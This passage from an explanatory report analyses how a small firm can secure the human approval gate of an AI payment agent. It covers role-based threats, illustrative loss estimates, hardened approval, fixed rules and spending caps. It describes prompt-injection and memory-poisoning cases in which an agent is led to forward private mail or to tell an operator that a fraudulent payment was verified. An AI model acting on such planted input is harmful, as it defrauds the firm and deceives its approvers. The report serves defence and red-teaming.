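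| Stranger who knows the agent's email address | Agent's mailbox | 5: harmful actions reach the gate | A bug report apparently exposed Cline's publishing credentials | After reading outside text, the agent can take only a few harmless actions without approval | The list of harmless actions may contain a mistake |
| IT administrator | Account settings and the software itself | 6: the software executes what she approved | A currency trader changed the software that recorded his trades | A log outside the administrator's control, which a manager reviews weekly | The firm learns of a change only afterwards |
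| Any other channel member | Payments channel | 7: the approver was paying attention | A contractor at Uber accepted a login prompt after rejecting several | A question holds one payment until someone has called the supplier | Managers may start to ignore questions |

The precedents vary in strength. The supplier's row has the best support, because many companies have lost large sums to fraud with false bank details. The help-desk row relies on allegations that Clorox has yet to prove, but the FBI and CISA describe the same weakness in their advisory. The contractor's row relies on an experiment with an unusually permissive setup. The Uber case involved logins, so it is only a loose parallel for a colleague who asks too many questions about payments. None of the seven precedents involved a thief getting a payment past an AI agent's approval gate.

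On this evidence, the firm should start with calls to suppliers and two-person resets. Next, it should check answers against the approver list, even though the evidence for this is weaker, because the check costs almost nothing once the software can do it.

The firm can also use the table for red teaming. A tester takes one role at a time, with only that role's access, and tries to get a harmless test payment approved. The tester should then try two roles together, because a control may depend on something that another role can change. For example, calling the supplier doesn't protect the firm if the junior employee can edit the phone number on file.

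### What an independent second check is worth

Ditz and colleagues advise practitioners to estimate how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it could do. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

Suppose that criminals send the firm 12 false requests a year to change a supplier's bank details. With one check in place, 10% succeed, and each success costs $120,000, which is close to the FBI's average loss per complaint. The expected loss per year is

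12 × 0.10 × $120,000 = $144,000.

The firm then adds a second check. If it stops a share s of the false requests that pass the first, the expected loss falls to

$144,000 × (1 − s).

| Second check | Share stopped | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $144,000 | 72% |
| Independent, such as a call to a number on file | 90% | $14,400 | 11% |
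| In the same channel as the first | 50% | $72,000 | 46% |

The last column assumes that the 12 attempts are independent of one another.

A second check in the same channel stops fewer requests because a criminal who controls the channel can defeat both checks at once. Suppose that the second check stops 90% of false requests when the criminal can't reach it and none when the criminal can. If the criminal can reach it in a share c of cases, the expected loss is

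$14,400 + $129,600 × c.

A loss of $72,000 corresponds to a c of about 44%. The firm can't measure c, but it can bring c close to zero by calling a phone number that was on file before the request arrived.

The choice between the two designs depends most on the assumption about how independent the second check is. The number of attempts, the success rate and the average loss affect both designs equally, so the independent check leaves one fifth as much loss as the other design whatever those figures are. The result is also sensitive to small failures in a good check. If the independent check stopped 80% of false requests instead of 90%, the remaining loss would double to $28,800.

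The size of the loss is much less certain, mainly because nobody has measured the success rate. With no second check, the firm would expect to lose $14,400 a year at a 1% success rate and $432,000 at 30%.

The firm can still decide whether to call suppliers without knowing the success rate of false requests. The calls take less than eight hours a year, which costs about $400 at $50 an hour. At a success rate of q, calls that stop 90% of the remaining false requests save $1,296,000 × q a year. They pay for themselves if more than about one false request in 3,000 would otherwise succeed. This leaves out the cost of delaying genuine changes, but that cost would have to be very high to reverse the result.

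An expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how bad a single loss can be. Arup lost about $25.6 million in one fraud, and a firm of 200 people might not survive a much smaller one. Such a firm has reason to limit the size of any single payment as well as its average loss.

### Keeping human approval and hardening it

One response to these risks is to keep the approval step and strengthen it. In *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) argues that securing agents requires verifiable human authorisation. Most of the controls in the role table fit this approach.

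European law also supports human control through Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The requirement does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed Article 14 among the duties that the original proposal would postpone. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the law is unlikely to settle how the example firm designs its gate.

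The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify agents and trace their actions to people. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One of its questions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, is how organisations can maintain accountability for agent actions tied to human approval. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* adds that the project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. NIST published a further paper, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October.

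Such a log would help the firm identify who approved a payment, but it would not show whether someone had deceived that person. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example that could occur in the payments channel. Someone plants a false entry in an agent's memory, which influences the agent's check of the policy requirements. The agent then tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified those requirements. The operator approves the fraudulent payment, and the log would correctly name the operator as the approver.

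The best objection to relying on approval is that people can't give enough attention to every request. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) says that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes free software security guidance, says that many developers already run coding agents with automatic acceptance switched on, without reviewing each change.

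This objection is much weaker for the example firm, whose managers would get only about one request a day.

Hardened approval relies on all seven premises. Software can largely ensure the four about identity, the right to approve, coverage and exact execution. The other three, about deception, honesty and attention, still depend heavily on people. Independent calls, different evidence for each approver and test requests make these three less likely to fail, but a login can't guarantee that they hold.

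### Replacing most approvals

Another approach is to let fixed rules or automated reviewers decide routine cases and send people only the exceptions. Anthropic has moved in this direction by making auto mode the default for many coding sessions. Work on common standards has also begun. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend the project's guidance to enforcement while agents are running.

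For the example firm, a fixed rule might allow a payment if the amount matches a confirmed order, the goods have arrived, and the account is the last one the supplier confirmed by phone. Software can apply this rule to every invoice, including the $9,000 ones that no manager sees today.

But a rule can check only what the people who wrote it thought of, and it can't detect false records. If an employee falsely records that she called the supplier, the rule will approve the payment every time. An AI reviewer can handle unexpected cases better, but it misses some harmful actions, so the firm shouldn't let a model decide who is allowed to do what. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting authorisation in the systems that the agent calls, which should check every request against policy. For example, the firm could have its bank refuse any payment to an account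 without a template.

With fixed rules, a routine payment no longer depends on a manager's login or attention. It still depends on honest people supplying true information, on the rules covering every harmful action, and on the software executing the same payment it checked. The second premise remains in a different form, because anyone who may change the rules can in effect approve thousands of payments at once. Two people should therefore approve any rule change, after seeing which of last month's payments the change would have affected. Exceptions still go to a manager, and for those the firm relies on all seven premises.

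### Making a wrong approval cheap

The firm could also assume that some bad requests will get through and limit the damage they can do. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and for enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury similarly calls for limits, set before an agent acts, on what it can reach if it is fooled. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this advice.

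Both describe a risk that OWASP lists as "excessive agency". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The 2025 guidance gives three causes: tools that can do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without a check. In its example, an assistant that should only summarise emails uses a tool that can also send them, and a malicious email leads it to forward private messages. A tool that could only read mail would have prevented this.

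The example firm's agent needs to read invoices, but it doesn't need to send mail to addresses of its choice or edit suppliers' phone numbers. Removing those abilities costs little. The firm could also cap the first payment to any changed account at $10,000 and hold the rest until the supplier has confirmed that the money arrived. In the illustration, the expected annual loss with only the first check would then be

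12 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $12,000.

That is slightly less than the $14,400 loss that remains with an independent second check. Together, the cap and the second check would reduce the loss to $1,200. A genuine supplier that had just changed banks would receive $10,000 of its $18,000 at once and the rest a day or two later.

The main objection is that an agent with very tight limits is not much use. A payment agent sometimes has to pay large bills. Limits also work much better for money than for information. The firm can cap a transfer, but it can't recall a customer list once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. Small losses can also add up, so the firm needs a monthly limit on the total paid to new or changed accounts. According to OWASP's guidance, limits on the rate of actions reduce damage and give people more time to notice a problem, but do not prevent it.

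The harm from a wrong approval also depends on how quickly the firm responds. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such systems, and its definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If a supplier's email led the example firm's agent to pay a thief, the payment would fall outside that definition. The firm should therefore write a broader definition that treats any payment to an unconfirmed account as an incident, whether an attacker, an employee or the agent caused it.

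More detailed US guidance may follow. NIST is developing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases in October 2026.

Strict limits make the firm less dependent on a manager's identity, honesty and attention, because a failure in any of these would cost less. They also reduce the harm from a false story. But the firm still relies on the fifth premise, since a limit on payments is useless if the agent can move money by another route, such as issuing refunds. It also relies on the second, because anyone who can raise the limit alone can undo the protection, and on the sixth, because the limit has to apply to the payment the software actually makes.

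The three approaches work together, and official advice often combines them. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents. OWASP's guidance on excessive agency also recommends narrow tools, authorisation outside the model and human approval for high-impact actions.

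For the example firm, this would mean adding a cap for changed accounts to its fixed rules and human approvals. Within a few days, an IT employee could list what the agent's account can do and who can change its limits. The outside accountant could then check both lists against the permissions in the bank, mail and payment systems.
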